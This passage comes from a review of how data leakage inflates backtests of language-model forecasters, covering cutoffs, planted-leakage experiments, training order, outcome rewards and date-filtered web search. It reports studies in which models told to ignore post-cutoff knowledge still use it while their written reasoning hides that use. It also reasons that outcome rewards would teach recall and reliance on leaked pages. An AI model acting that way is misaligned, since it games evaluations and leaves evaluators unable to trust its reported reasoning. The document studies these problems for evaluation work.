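Some of the training results satisfy one bound but not the other. Mantic tested its trained GPT-OSS-120B on a tournament from the second quarter of 2025, about a year after the model's stated cutoff but before OpenAI released the weights in August 2025. Leakage is unlikely because the model's measured knowledge ends so early, but the release date does not rule it out. Requiring questions to postdate the release excludes usable ones, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after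 the stated cutoff instead. However, stated cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so the two rules increasingly exclude the same questions.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Researchers who want more questions sometimes tell a model to pretend that the date is earlier and to ignore what it learned about later events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models, using 1 January 2023 as the pretended date. The test used Metaculus tournament questions, with about 200 questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff and about 276 that had resolved after all of the cutoffs. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get far more coverage.

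This gap reflects more than failure to follow instructions, because a forecaster who knew nothing of what happened after January 2023 would still find events in 2023 easier to predict than events in 2025, which are further away. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored about the same on both groups (0.232 and 0.243), but this doesn't rule out an effect of time, because they answered each question within two weeks of its opening and so always had recent news.

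A second comparison by Li and colleagues is more convincing. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. If both models had obeyed the instruction to use only knowledge up to January 2023, they should have scored about the same, as they did on later questions. Instead, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better).

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning wrote explanations free of forbidden facts in 98.8% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the other models. But their gap between the two groups of questions was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067.

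Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, avoid comparing different periods. In one prompt, the date is 15 May 2005, the Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. The model must forecast the interest rate a year ahead without using knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and the same ban, but gives the date as 15 February 2030. A model that obeys the ban has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should differ only by random variation.

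Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for interest rates, inflation and growth at 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. All three open-weight models they tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed for all three variables. The forecasts under the real and fake dates differed most around the financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one.

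DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for 2008 show how hard such leakage is to see. They cited an interest rate of only 1% as a sign of a weak economy, which sounds sensible. But when the model was given the same rate with a date in 2030, its explanation described inflation as the greater danger.

A model could fail the test without using banned information, for example by treating 2030 as an unusual year. To check for this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for many future dates, about which the models could know nothing. These forecasts varied somewhat, and some of Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the season, but the differences were usually much smaller than those between real and fake dates. The ban also covered the three years before each real date, so a model may fail because it used news from those years or because it knew the outcome. In a second version without this three-year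 interval, Qwen3 explained an inflation forecast made as of August 2008 by citing a collapse in oil prices that happened later that year. The test can detect that a model used banned information, but it does not measure how much this improved the model's score.

Better instructions help but don't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used questions from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) in which the answer changes because of a later event that the question doesn't mention. When simply told to answer as of an earlier date, GPT-4o gave the right answer for that date in about 51% of cases. Asking it to reason step by step cut this to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later facts. The best prompt, which had the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates, reached 66%.

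### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Many researchers look for the effect of a model's memory on its score rather than trying to suppress that memory. They compare the model's results on questions that resolved before its cutoff with its results on later ones, and treat a large advantage on the earlier questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested this check by running it where leakage should have been impossible.

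They took five flagship models and used only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that keeps adding new forecasting questions. For each one they computed

score = (c − y)² − (p − y)²

where c is the crowd forecast, p the model's forecast and y the outcome, so a positive score means that the model beat the crowd. They then split each model's questions into an older and a newer half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, and would have failed the usual check.

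Recency knowledge, the legitimate advantage of having trained on recent news, explains this pattern, because the older questions resolved closer to each model's cutoff. The exception was MiniMax-M3, whose January 2026 cutoff left only a short period to test. When Zhang and Stadie restricted the comparison to that period for all five models, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was statistically significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

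Zhang and Stadie also take the shrinking gaps as a sign that the stated cutoffs are accurate, but the evidence for that is weaker. The common period starts in March 2026, so even if GPT-5's training text had run a few months past its stated cutoff of September 2024, the comparison would have excluded the affected questions. The recency explanation is still more likely for four models from different developers.

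A theorem in the same paper shows that collecting more scores would not help. A model's error on questions from before its cutoff is the error it would have made without leakage, minus the amount leakage removed. The backtest measures only the resulting error. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before the cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. There may have been no leakage, with the earlier score lower because the model's knowledge of that period was fresher. Alternatively, the model's error without leakage could have been 0.20 in both periods, and leakage lowered the earlier score by 0.05. Both explanations predict the same scores on every question, however many questions there are.

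Equal scores on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage, since the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have offset the difference. Skill is equally hard to isolate, because it is part of the error the model would have made without leakage, which is unknown.

In this example, the theorem allows the inflation (the amount by which leakage improved the average score) to be anything from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is absurd because it requires an honest forecaster who is certain and wrong every time. If we assume the honest forecasts were no worse than always saying 50%, the range shrinks to 0 to 0.10, which is still wider than most gains developers report from training. Researchers need information from outside the backtest to narrow it further.

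### How much a partial memory is worth

Although scores cannot reveal how much leaked, Zhang and Stadie can say where leakage would matter most. They assume that leaked information pulls a forecast part of the way from its honest value h towards the outcome y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

The weight w is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if it has simply memorised the answer. Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y), so the squared error is

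(p − y)² = (1 − w)²(h − y)²

Without the leak, the error would have been (h − y)². The inflation is the difference between the two:

inflation = (h − y)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = honest error × w(2 − w)

Suppose that an honest forecaster would have given 0.3 to an event that then happened. The honest error is 0.49.

| Pull towards the outcome, w | Forecast | Error | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
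| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

A leak that moves a forecast only halfway to the truth removes three quarters of its squared error, because squaring penalizes large errors more heavily. If an event happens, raising its forecast from 0.3 to 0.65 cuts the squared error from 0.49 to 0.1225, yet 0.65 doesn't look like the forecast of a model that has read the answer.

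The other factor is the error the model would have made without knowing the outcome. If it would have given a probability of 0.9 to an event that happened, its squared error would have been 0.01, and even perfect recall of the outcome could not reduce the error by more than that. Leakage therefore improves scores most on events that surprised forecasters and that the training text covered well. Two question sets with the same share of leaked outcomes can inflate scores by very different amounts.

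The formula assumes that leaked information never misleads. It does not cover, for instance, a model that remembers a false early report and moves its forecast away from the truth.

### Planting leakage on purpose

To test these ideas against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie created the leakage themselves. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open-weight model, on the same 95 million tokens of filler text (a token is a word or part of a word). They mixed in short news-style documents about ForecastBench questions that had resolved before April 2026. One copy was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, and the other, the control, on the same documents with the outcomes removed. They also checked that another language model could answer each question from the first version but not from the second.

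Zhang and Stadie excluded questions that the base model already answered correctly with confidence, which left 988. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. On questions with no documents, the difference between the two copies' scores was within chance (−0.003). With 1 document, the first copy's Brier score improved by about 0.01 relative to the control. The improvement was about 0.04 with 16 documents and 0.063 with 64.

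The control copy also forecast better than the untrained base model, so comparing the two copies separates the effect of the outcomes from the effect of reading about the topics.

Leakage was also concentrated where the formula predicts. Among the questions with 64 documents, inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved, without using the scores they wanted to predict, and the formula then matched seven of the ten groups they checked. Its largest error was on the hardest questions, where it predicted too much inflation. The model seems to have used less of the leaked information on those questions, moving its forecasts only about 16% of the way to the outcome, compared with about half on easier questions.

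The model was trained on these documents in a short extra round, and they stated each outcome plainly. Ordinary news is more scattered, so the doses do not translate directly into numbers of web pages. Zhang and Stadie provide some evidence from full pretraining. They reanalysed the Hubble models, which other researchers had trained from scratch with test documents inserted a known number of times. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points. Those tests measured knowledge and reasoning rather than forecasting.

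### Measuring leakage with outside information

One way to detect leakage is to check whether a model's score worsens suddenly at its training cutoff, a method statisticians call regression discontinuity. The model's background knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from its training text, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A sudden change there therefore suggests leakage, even if the score also worsens slowly on both sides.

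In the planted experiment, the copy that had read the outcomes scored 0.052 better in the 90 days before the artificial cutoff than in the 90 days after it. The control's difference was 0.012, which was within chance. The method found the leak at the right date, but the 0.052 jump was about twice the true average inflation per question, 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes (83%) were No, and the model had picked up a general lean towards No. This lowered its score only a little before the cutoff, when most answers were No, and more afterwards, when Yes was more common. A jump thus measures the total effect of the leaked text at the boundary, including side effects on questions whose answers the model never saw.

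The jump at the cutoff can also understate leakage. Text about events just before the cutoff may not have reached the training data yet, and some events just after it, such as an election with decisive polls, are nearly settled in advance. The method also measures leakage only near the cutoff, so extending the estimate to older questions requires an assumption about how performance without leakage would have changed over time.

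A clean control model can cover the whole period. This is a second model whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved. If its honest performance changes over time in the same way as that of the model under test, then

inflation = change in the tested model's error − change in the control's error

where each change runs from the questions before the tested model's cutoff to those after it. The control may be better or worse overall, since a constant difference cancels. Researchers can then add the estimated inflation to the measured Brier score to get a corrected one. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

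Finding a suitable control is hard. An old, weak model may use recent information so poorly that its scores hardly change over time, and the calculation then counts the tested model's use of that information as leakage. Zhang and Stadie show this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose before-and-after gap was 0.060 without a control. They had selected GPT-5 as the control in advance because its forecasts followed a similar pattern, and using it reduced the estimate to 0.020, which was not statistically significant. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a deliberately bad match, the estimate was 0.055.

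*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) has a related difficulty with economic forecasts. It compares modern models with small models trained on text with strict date cutoffs, and finds that the modern models recall outcomes these small models cannot know. But it also includes a small model whose training text covers all the outcomes. The modern models' advantage over that model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it remains unclear whether larger models remember more than small ones.

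Zhang and Stadie also reworded each question several times and looked for a statistical trace of leaked evidence. This method worked on the planted leaks after careful calibration. On real data, the result depended on which of two standard calibration methods they used, so they recommend the rewording method only for detection.

### What the audits of released models found

Zhang and Stadie then looked for leakage in released models. They tested four for a jump at each model's stated cutoff, relative to MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. For five, they compared results before and after July 2025 with GPT-5's. None of the nine estimates was significantly positive. The last column gives the smallest true effect that each test would detect 80% of the time.

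| Test | Model | Estimated inflation | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at own cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| | Kimi-K2.6 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Matched control | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| | Kimi-K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

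The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, probably because GPT-5 was an imperfect control and the method subtracted too much. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so its training text may cover questions from both before and after July 2025. The test would also miss any leakage that was equally strong in both periods.

A more sensitive comparison by Zhang and Stadie did find what they call "a contamination footprint, not an accusation". They compared GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with live forecasts from two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. The live forecasts, kept by ForecastBench, were submitted while questions were still open, so they cannot contain leaked outcomes. Relative to those two models, GPT-5.5 did better by 0.078 in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to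 0.124).

They offer a plausible reason why their other test of GPT-5.5 gave only 0.034. The comparison models in that test had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have learned the same outcomes, so subtracting those models' scores would have removed some of the leakage from the result.

The result is good evidence of a break around that date, but its size is uncertain. Only 60 questions fall before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it. The same method produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no model had a cutoff, and some of these were statistically significant. Moving the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier should still have produced a jump of about 0.042, but Zhang and Stadie found −0.017, with only 18 questions before the earlier date. If there are side effects like those in the planted experiment, the average gain from memory may also be well below 0.078.

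To check that the method can detect real leakage, Zhang and Stadie applied it to dated programming problems, where earlier work had documented contamination. GPT-4o's solve rate on problems dated before its own cutoff was 9.0 percentage points higher than the comparison models' results would predict, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other dates tested.

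The negative results on forecasting don't rule out leakage large enough to matter. Planting sixteen documents per question improved the Brier score by about 0.04, and training improved the score of Turtel and colleagues' first model by 0.025. Both improvements are smaller than every figure in the last column of the table, so all nine tests could easily have missed leakage as large as that model's entire gain from training. When developers compare one model before and after training, much of this leakage should cancel, because both versions have memorized the same information, unless training teaches the model to use it better. It doesn't cancel when they compare the trained model with a crowd forecast or with a model that has an earlier cutoff.

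## Leakage created by the forecasting training set

Comparing a model before and after forecasting-specific training removes much of the effect of what the base model had memorized, but not the effect of leakage from the training questions. Only the trained version has learned from those questions' outcomes, which contain information about other events, possibly including events in the test.

### How one outcome gives away another

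In Paleka and colleagues' example, a forecaster can take a shortcut by working back from an election result to the primaries. We can illustrate how much this can improve its score using invented numbers. Suppose a candidate has a 40% chance of winning the primary and, after winning it, a 50% chance of winning the election. Their overall chance of winning the election is then 20%. An honest forecaster gives 0.4 for the primary and has an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 (lower is better).

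A model that knows the election result can do better. If the candidate won the election, the candidate must have won the primary, so the model says 1 and its error is zero. If the candidate lost the election, the chance of a primary win falls to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Weighting the two cases gives

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.1875 = 0.15

The score improves from 0.24 to 0.15, although the model has learned nothing about how to forecast primaries.

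The model learns the election result only through the reward, which conveys little information when the question is yes-or-no. The reward can convey more when the question is free-form, because the rewarded answer contains the winner's name.

If both questions are in the training set, the model learns less than the rewards suggest. If the question about the primary is in the test set, the test score is too high.

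How often questions are linked this closely depends on the set. In Zhang and Stadie's planted-leakage experiment, one copy of the model had read the outcomes of several hundred questions, but it had no measurable advantage over the control on questions without documents of their own (95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.017). Close links were apparently uncommon in that mixed set, though the interval doesn't rule out a benefit more than half the size of a typical training gain. Such links could be much more common in a set with thirty questions about one election.

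### Why date order is only a partial remedy

Sorting the training questions by date does not fully prevent leakage, because each question has both an as-of date and a resolution date. Suppose the election question has an as-of date in January and resolves in November, while the primary question has an as-of date in February and resolves in June. Sorting by as-of date puts the election first, so the model learns the November result before it forecasts the primary. Sorting by resolution date avoids this by putting the primary first, but the model then forecasts the election "as of January" after learning who won the primary in June.

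Sorting therefore shortens the horizon, as Paleka and colleagues warn, and in a large training set the horizon can become very short. OpenForecaster's 52,183 free-form training questions resolved over 16 months, or about 107 a day, and Chandak and colleagues trained in batches of 256. In date order, each batch would cover two or three days of news. The articles in the prompts stopped a month before each resolution date, so the model could have learned from earlier batches about events several weeks newer than the articles it was reading.

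Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorting training questions by resolution date and shuffling them at random. The most likely explanation is that shortcuts between the questions were too rare or too weak to matter much. Each question came from a different article, and the articles ranged from geopolitics to local crime and entertainment.

The result is weaker evidence than it sounds. They give no figures for it, and they made their design choices on a validation set of only 207 questions, where a difference of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Their final run also went through the data five times. If the comparison did the same, date order protected only the first pass, because the model had seen every outcome by the start of the second. The finding is also irrelevant to leakage into the test, because both versions have learned from the same outcomes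 by the end of training.

Training on questions that are still open avoids the shortcut, because the events that decide them have not happened when the model makes its forecasts. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day. At 20:00 it collects questions that should resolve the next day, has the model search the web and forecast, and stores the whole record. At 20:30 the next evening it looks up the outcomes, computes the Brier rewards and updates the model's weights.

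The drawback is that every question has a horizon of about one day. Even then, on average 36% of the outcomes were not available at the scheduled time, and Han and colleagues discarded those questions. Longer horizons would add another problem, because the training method is designed for forecasts from a recent version of the model. After a year of waiting, the stored forecasts would come from a version hundreds of updates old.

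Paleka and colleagues would ideally penalize memorization so that a model learns how to forecast without learning what happened. They do not say how to build such a penalty.

### The trained model has a later cutoff

A backtest of a trained model cannot rely on the base model's training cutoff. The date that matters is

effective cutoff = the latest of: the base model's cutoff, the last outcome in the training set, the last article in the training prompts

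The model may not have learned much from that last stretch, but a tester cannot verify this and has to assume that it might have. A clean test question therefore needs an as-of date, not just a resolution date, after the effective cutoff. If a question has an as-of date in February and resolves in April, and the training set includes events from March, the model has been trained on information that a forecaster in February could not have had.

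The table compares five projects on this point.

| Project | Training questions | Test questions | How the dates relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000 from Polymarket; later runs add 100,000 machine-written ones | 1,265 from Polymarket | Every test as-of date falls after the last training resolution |
| OpenForecaster, by Chandak and colleagues | Resolved January 2024 to April 2025 | 302, resolved May to August 2025 | Test follows training; the validation set comes from July 2025 |
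| AlphaBet, by Ye and colleagues | As-of dates 1 August 2025 to 28 February 2026 | 230 events, March to May 2026 | Test follows training; validation events closed in January and February 2026 |
| Mantic, in its post for Thinking Machines | August 2024 to December 2025 | A tournament from the second quarter of 2025 | The training period surrounds the test period |
| FutureWorld, by Han and colleagues | Eight days of questions, each due to resolve the next day | 500, the same for all nine daily versions | All versions took the test on one day, after the eight days of training |

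Turtel and colleagues use the strictest rule, because it compares the as-of dates of the test questions with the dates of the training outcomes. Their best score, 0.190, comes from the larger run, which added 100,000 training questions. They say they mixed these in by date and left the test set unchanged, so the score is free of this leakage only if the date rule also covered the added questions.

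OpenForecaster's training questions all resolved before its test questions did, but some resolved after the as-of dates of the earliest test questions. For a test question that resolved on 10 May, the model read articles up to about 10 April, but it had trained on questions that resolved as late as the end of April. The untrained model read the same articles but had not learned from those later outcomes. This could affect results on the 94 test questions that resolved in May, but would hardly affect results on those from the summer.

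Newspapers often report events late, so a question written from a May article may concern something that happened in April, within the training period. Chandak and colleagues therefore had a model with web search find the earliest date on which each test question could have resolved, and removed the questions whose dates were too early. Their July validation set lies inside the test period, but they used it only to choose between designs, so the model was not trained on July's outcomes.

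Mantic's post describes the tournament questions as unseen. It does not say whether Mantic removed training questions about overlapping events.

A clean split between training and test questions takes time. AlphaBet's base model came out on 28 July 2025. Ye and colleagues used the next seven months for training and validation and the following three for testing, so the base model was about ten months old when the test period ended. A developer who wants a result sooner has to accept fewer training questions, a shorter test or some overlap.

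### Repeated passes over the same questions

Machine-learning developers usually go through a training set several times. When Turtel and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, they used each question only once, in date order. They report that going back to old questions caused "severe over-fitting" because the model "learns the future" on later passes.

A proper scoring rule favours honest probabilities when outcomes vary in line with those probabilities. If a model trains on a thousand different events that each have a 30% chance, about 300 of them happen, and 0.3 is the best answer. But when the training set repeats one of those events ten times, the outcome is the same every time, so the best answer is 0 or 1. A model that recognizes the question therefore gets the highest reward by memorizing the result.

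Under their time split, this kind of overfitting would probably lower the test score, since memorized answers don't help with later events. It would inflate the score only if the test covered the same period as the training set.

Turtel and colleagues do not quantify the harm from reusing outcomes, and other projects have reused them without obvious harm. OpenForecaster made five training passes over about 54,000 questions and still got better at forecasting later events. Its training set was more than five times as large as Turtel and colleagues' original one, which may have made individual answers harder to memorize.

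AlphaBet also reuses outcomes, since it forecasts each event as of several dates. It did better than the version Ye and colleagues trained on single dates. Repeating an outcome with different evidence may do less harm than repeating the same prompt, because the model still has to learn how the evidence should change its forecast.

### Rewarding recall

A related problem arises when the base model has already learned the answers to some training questions. Suppose an event happened and the model generates four answers. Three are based on reasoning from the evidence and give a probability of 0.3. The fourth is based on recall of the event and gives 0.98. The first three each get a reward of −0.49, and the fourth gets −0.0004. Subtracting the group average of −0.368 gives the first three an advantage of −0.122 each and the fourth an advantage of +0.367. The update therefore discourages careful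 reasoning and encourages recall. The model can't recall events after its cutoff, so this training could lead it to make confident forecasts about them without evidence.

The harm is greatest for facts that the model has only partly memorized. If the model has memorized the event well enough that all four answers give a probability of 0.98, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

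Ye and colleagues avoided this by using only events from after the release of their base model, and Mantic by using only events from after its base model's stated cutoff. Chandak and colleagues could not apply such a rule exactly, because the developer of their base model, Qwen3, gives no cutoff. Qwen3's answers about its cutoff were usually October 2023 or June 2024, and its output tended to treat events in 2024 as still to come. Chandak and colleagues start their training questions in January 2024 and consider it acceptable that some concern events before the model's cutoff. That seems reasonable if the model learned little about 2024, but a model's statements about its own knowledge are poor evidence of what it learned.

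One of their side experiments probably had more of this leakage. They trained a version on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold that spanned five years, so the base model's training text must have covered many of the outcomes. This version improved on later yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Its score on free-form questions hardly changed (from −0.009 to 0.004, where higher is better), while a version trained on free-form questions reached 0.086. The difference in format is enough to explain this, so the experiment does not show whether rewarding the model for recalling outcomes did any damage.

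### Newer facts without leaked outcomes

Training can give a model more recent information even when no training outcome reveals a test answer. A model trained on thousands of questions and articles from last winter may learn who now runs a ministry or which bill has stalled. This recency knowledge is not forecasting skill, and it goes out of date.

Zhang and Stadie measured how much such knowledge can improve a model's forecasts. They trained a control copy of the base model on documents about the test topics with the outcomes removed. A language model had written these documents as news articles, encyclopedia entries and analysts' notes. On questions about those topics, the control copy's Brier score was 0.036 better than the base model's (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.044).

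By comparison, Turtel and colleagues report a total gain of 0.025 from outcome-based training. The two figures come from different models and question sets, so the comparison doesn't establish that newer facts explain that gain. But an effect of this kind can be as large as the improvements developers report.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary forecasting training. The control copy was trained on documents about the test questions themselves, whereas a forecasting model trains on other questions. The control copy also learned to predict every word of those documents. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model only on the words it writes itself, and Han and colleagues, for example, exclude search results from the update. With this kind of training, a fact from an article can enter the weights only if the model repeats it in its reasoning or if the fact helps determine which answers score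 well.

The selection of questions may also have inflated the figure. Excluding questions that the base model already answered correctly with confidence made it look worse than it was, and almost any further training would have improved some of its bad forecasts. The documents may also have contained faint traces of the outcomes, because the model that wrote them had information about what happened.

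If newer facts were the main source of a gain, the gain should shrink as the test moves further from the training period. Chandak and colleagues split their test by month and report that the trained model stayed ahead of the original in every month from May to August. But only 47 questions resolved in August, so the test might miss a gradual decline.

Ye and colleagues also tested their base model and AlphaBet without any articles, so the forecasts relied on what was in the models' weights. The base model had a multi-outcome Brier score of 0.801, and AlphaBet had 0.765. Giving every option an equal chance scores 0.771, so the base model did worse than that and AlphaBet did only slightly better. Most of the improvement could therefore come from less overconfidence rather than absorbed facts. When both models read the same articles, AlphaBet's lead grew from 0.035 to about 0.06. If its advantage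 had come mainly from newer facts, giving both models the relevant news should have reduced the lead.

FutureWorld's daily versions are harder to interpret. FutureWorld tested all nine on the same questions on the same day, so none had easier questions or fresher search results. But the last version had learned from eight days of outcomes that the first had not. The past week's results are useful for questions such as whether the temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range the next day. Every version had to search before answering and could in principle look those results up, but the last version may have needed the search less. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved over the eight days, but the comparison does not show how much of that improvement would last.

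### A control without outcome rewards

To separate these effects, a developer needs a control model that starts from the same base and trains on the same questions and articles, with a reward that does not depend on what happened. The total gain then splits into two parts:

base − trained = (base − control) + (control − trained)

where each term is a Brier score on the same test. The first part contains newer facts, better formatting and any other effect of the additional training. The second is what the outcomes added. It can still include leaked answers as well as skill, so the control does not replace a clean time split.

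Rewarding the control only for a properly formatted answer, as Levy did in the mathematics experiment, may not be enough. Once every answer has the right format, all rewards are equal and all advantages are zero, so the control stops changing while the other model continues to train. The control would then learn fewer facts, and the difference would look like an effect of the outcomes. A better control needs a reward that still distinguishes between answers without using the outcome.

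Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a forecaster with a reward of this kind, although they did not intend it as a control. Another language model, GLM-5.2, graded each stage of the forecaster's research without knowing the outcomes. It graded the searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping. A stage that contained invented facts, leaked outcomes or invalid probabilities got −1, and any other stage got the average of its grades, between 0 and 1.

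The test used 126 Polymarket questions from 31 August to 5 September 2026, with the trained and untrained models in the same scaffold. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.193, which fell to 0.162 after training on example transcripts and to 0.147 after reinforcement learning with the grades. The total gain of 0.046 is almost twice that of Turtel and colleagues, though on a different and much smaller test. The rewards did not use any outcomes.

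This model is not a pure control, because the grades are meant to teach good research habits and the model may learn both facts and skills from the transcripts. But it shows that a large improvement after training is not, by itself, evidence that a model learned from outcomes. Training a version of Chai and colleagues' model from the same starting point on the same questions, but with Brier rewards, would show what the outcomes add.

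## Search results that reveal the future

A model trained only on data from before the as-of date can still learn the outcome during a backtest if its search tool returns a page written later. Developers accept this risk because models forecast badly without search. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 resolved Polymarket events, each as of several dates. Without search, the average multi-outcome Brier score (lower is better) stayed near 0.769 however close the event was, barely better than the 0.771 from giving every option an equal chance. With a dated news archive, the average improved from 0.670 in the first third of the forecast dates to 0.606 in the last third.

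A search engine's own date limit, such as Google's "before:" operator, lets a lot of later pages into a backtest, even though setting it to the as-of date is the obvious way to keep them out.

### How later information gets past a date limit

A search engine gives a web page one date, but the page may keep changing for years. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, using a cutoff date of November 2021. One result was a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had since added launches up to 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose own text revealed nothing about later events, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Comments and advertisements can also reveal later events.

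Some page dates are wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September of that year. They got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize, which the committee did not announce until October. Checking the date printed on the page doesn't fully solve the problem either. El Lahib and colleagues found a page labelled as last updated in 2020 that contained a passage about Finland joining NATO in 2023.

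Financial pages are especially likely to reveal future values because new data keeps being added to their tables. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict the closing value of Japan's Nikkei index on 23 January 2026 as if it were the day before. With unrestricted search, the first result was a Yahoo Finance price table, and the model copied the exact figure, 53,846.87, from the preview. A date limit would probably not have helped, because the new table was at an old address.

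A page can also reveal an outcome by what it leaves out. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a search by El Lahib and colleagues returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that the answer was no.

Ranking is the hardest source of leakage to remove, because it can reveal the future even when every page is old. A search engine limited to pages from 2019 still orders them with today's algorithm, which reflects what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, a prominent result explained the Electoral College, which people associate with that date because of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The top result was a more ordinary failure, a later page with the wrong date. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December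 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous during the pandemic. A forecaster in 2018 would hardly have expected a virus laboratory to feature so prominently in a search for a city of millions, though Paleka and colleagues cannot prove that hindsight caused these rankings.

### How often it happens and how much scores rise

El Lahib and colleagues measured the problem on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using each question's opening date as the search cutoff. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo. A language model that knew the outcome then graded each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (the answer itself).

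| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the limit | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly suggests the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The lower two rows count a question if any of about a hundred pages leaks, so a forecaster that reads ten pages would meet fewer leaks. The grades are also imperfect. Human annotators gave the same grade as the model on 76% of 134 pages, although most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Leakage was worse for older questions, whose pages have had more time to change. When the date limit fell in 2021, 46% of the pages Google returned contained information from after the limit, compared with 27% when it fell in 2025.

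To see the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B different groups of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with an average of 74 clean pages per question. With only the pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer, about five per question, the score was 0.108.

That improvement of 0.134 is an upper estimate for ordinary use, because all 93 questions had a page that revealed the answer and the model did not have to find that page among clean ones. If 41% of questions benefited this much and the others not at all, the average score would improve by about 0.055, more than twice the 0.025 that Turtel and colleagues gained from training. The calculation is rough, but even half of that effect would be as large as the training gain.

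In *Agentic Time Machine*, Chai and colleagues report a larger fall. They tested five models on 61 past questions from FutureX, and scores were 25 to 37 points out of 100 lower with a leak filter than with unrestricted web search. The unrestricted search had no date limit, so the result does not measure how badly date limits fail. Leaks can also change models' rankings as well as inflate their scores, because some models benefit more than others. GLM-5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 with unrestricted search (67.5 to 64.4) but lower with the filter (30.9 to 33.1).

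### What training could add

A model without outcome-based training may ignore or discount a leaked page it finds. Outcome-based training rewards the answers that used the page, so it should teach the model to look for such pages and rely on them. This is an inference from how the reward works, not a measured result.

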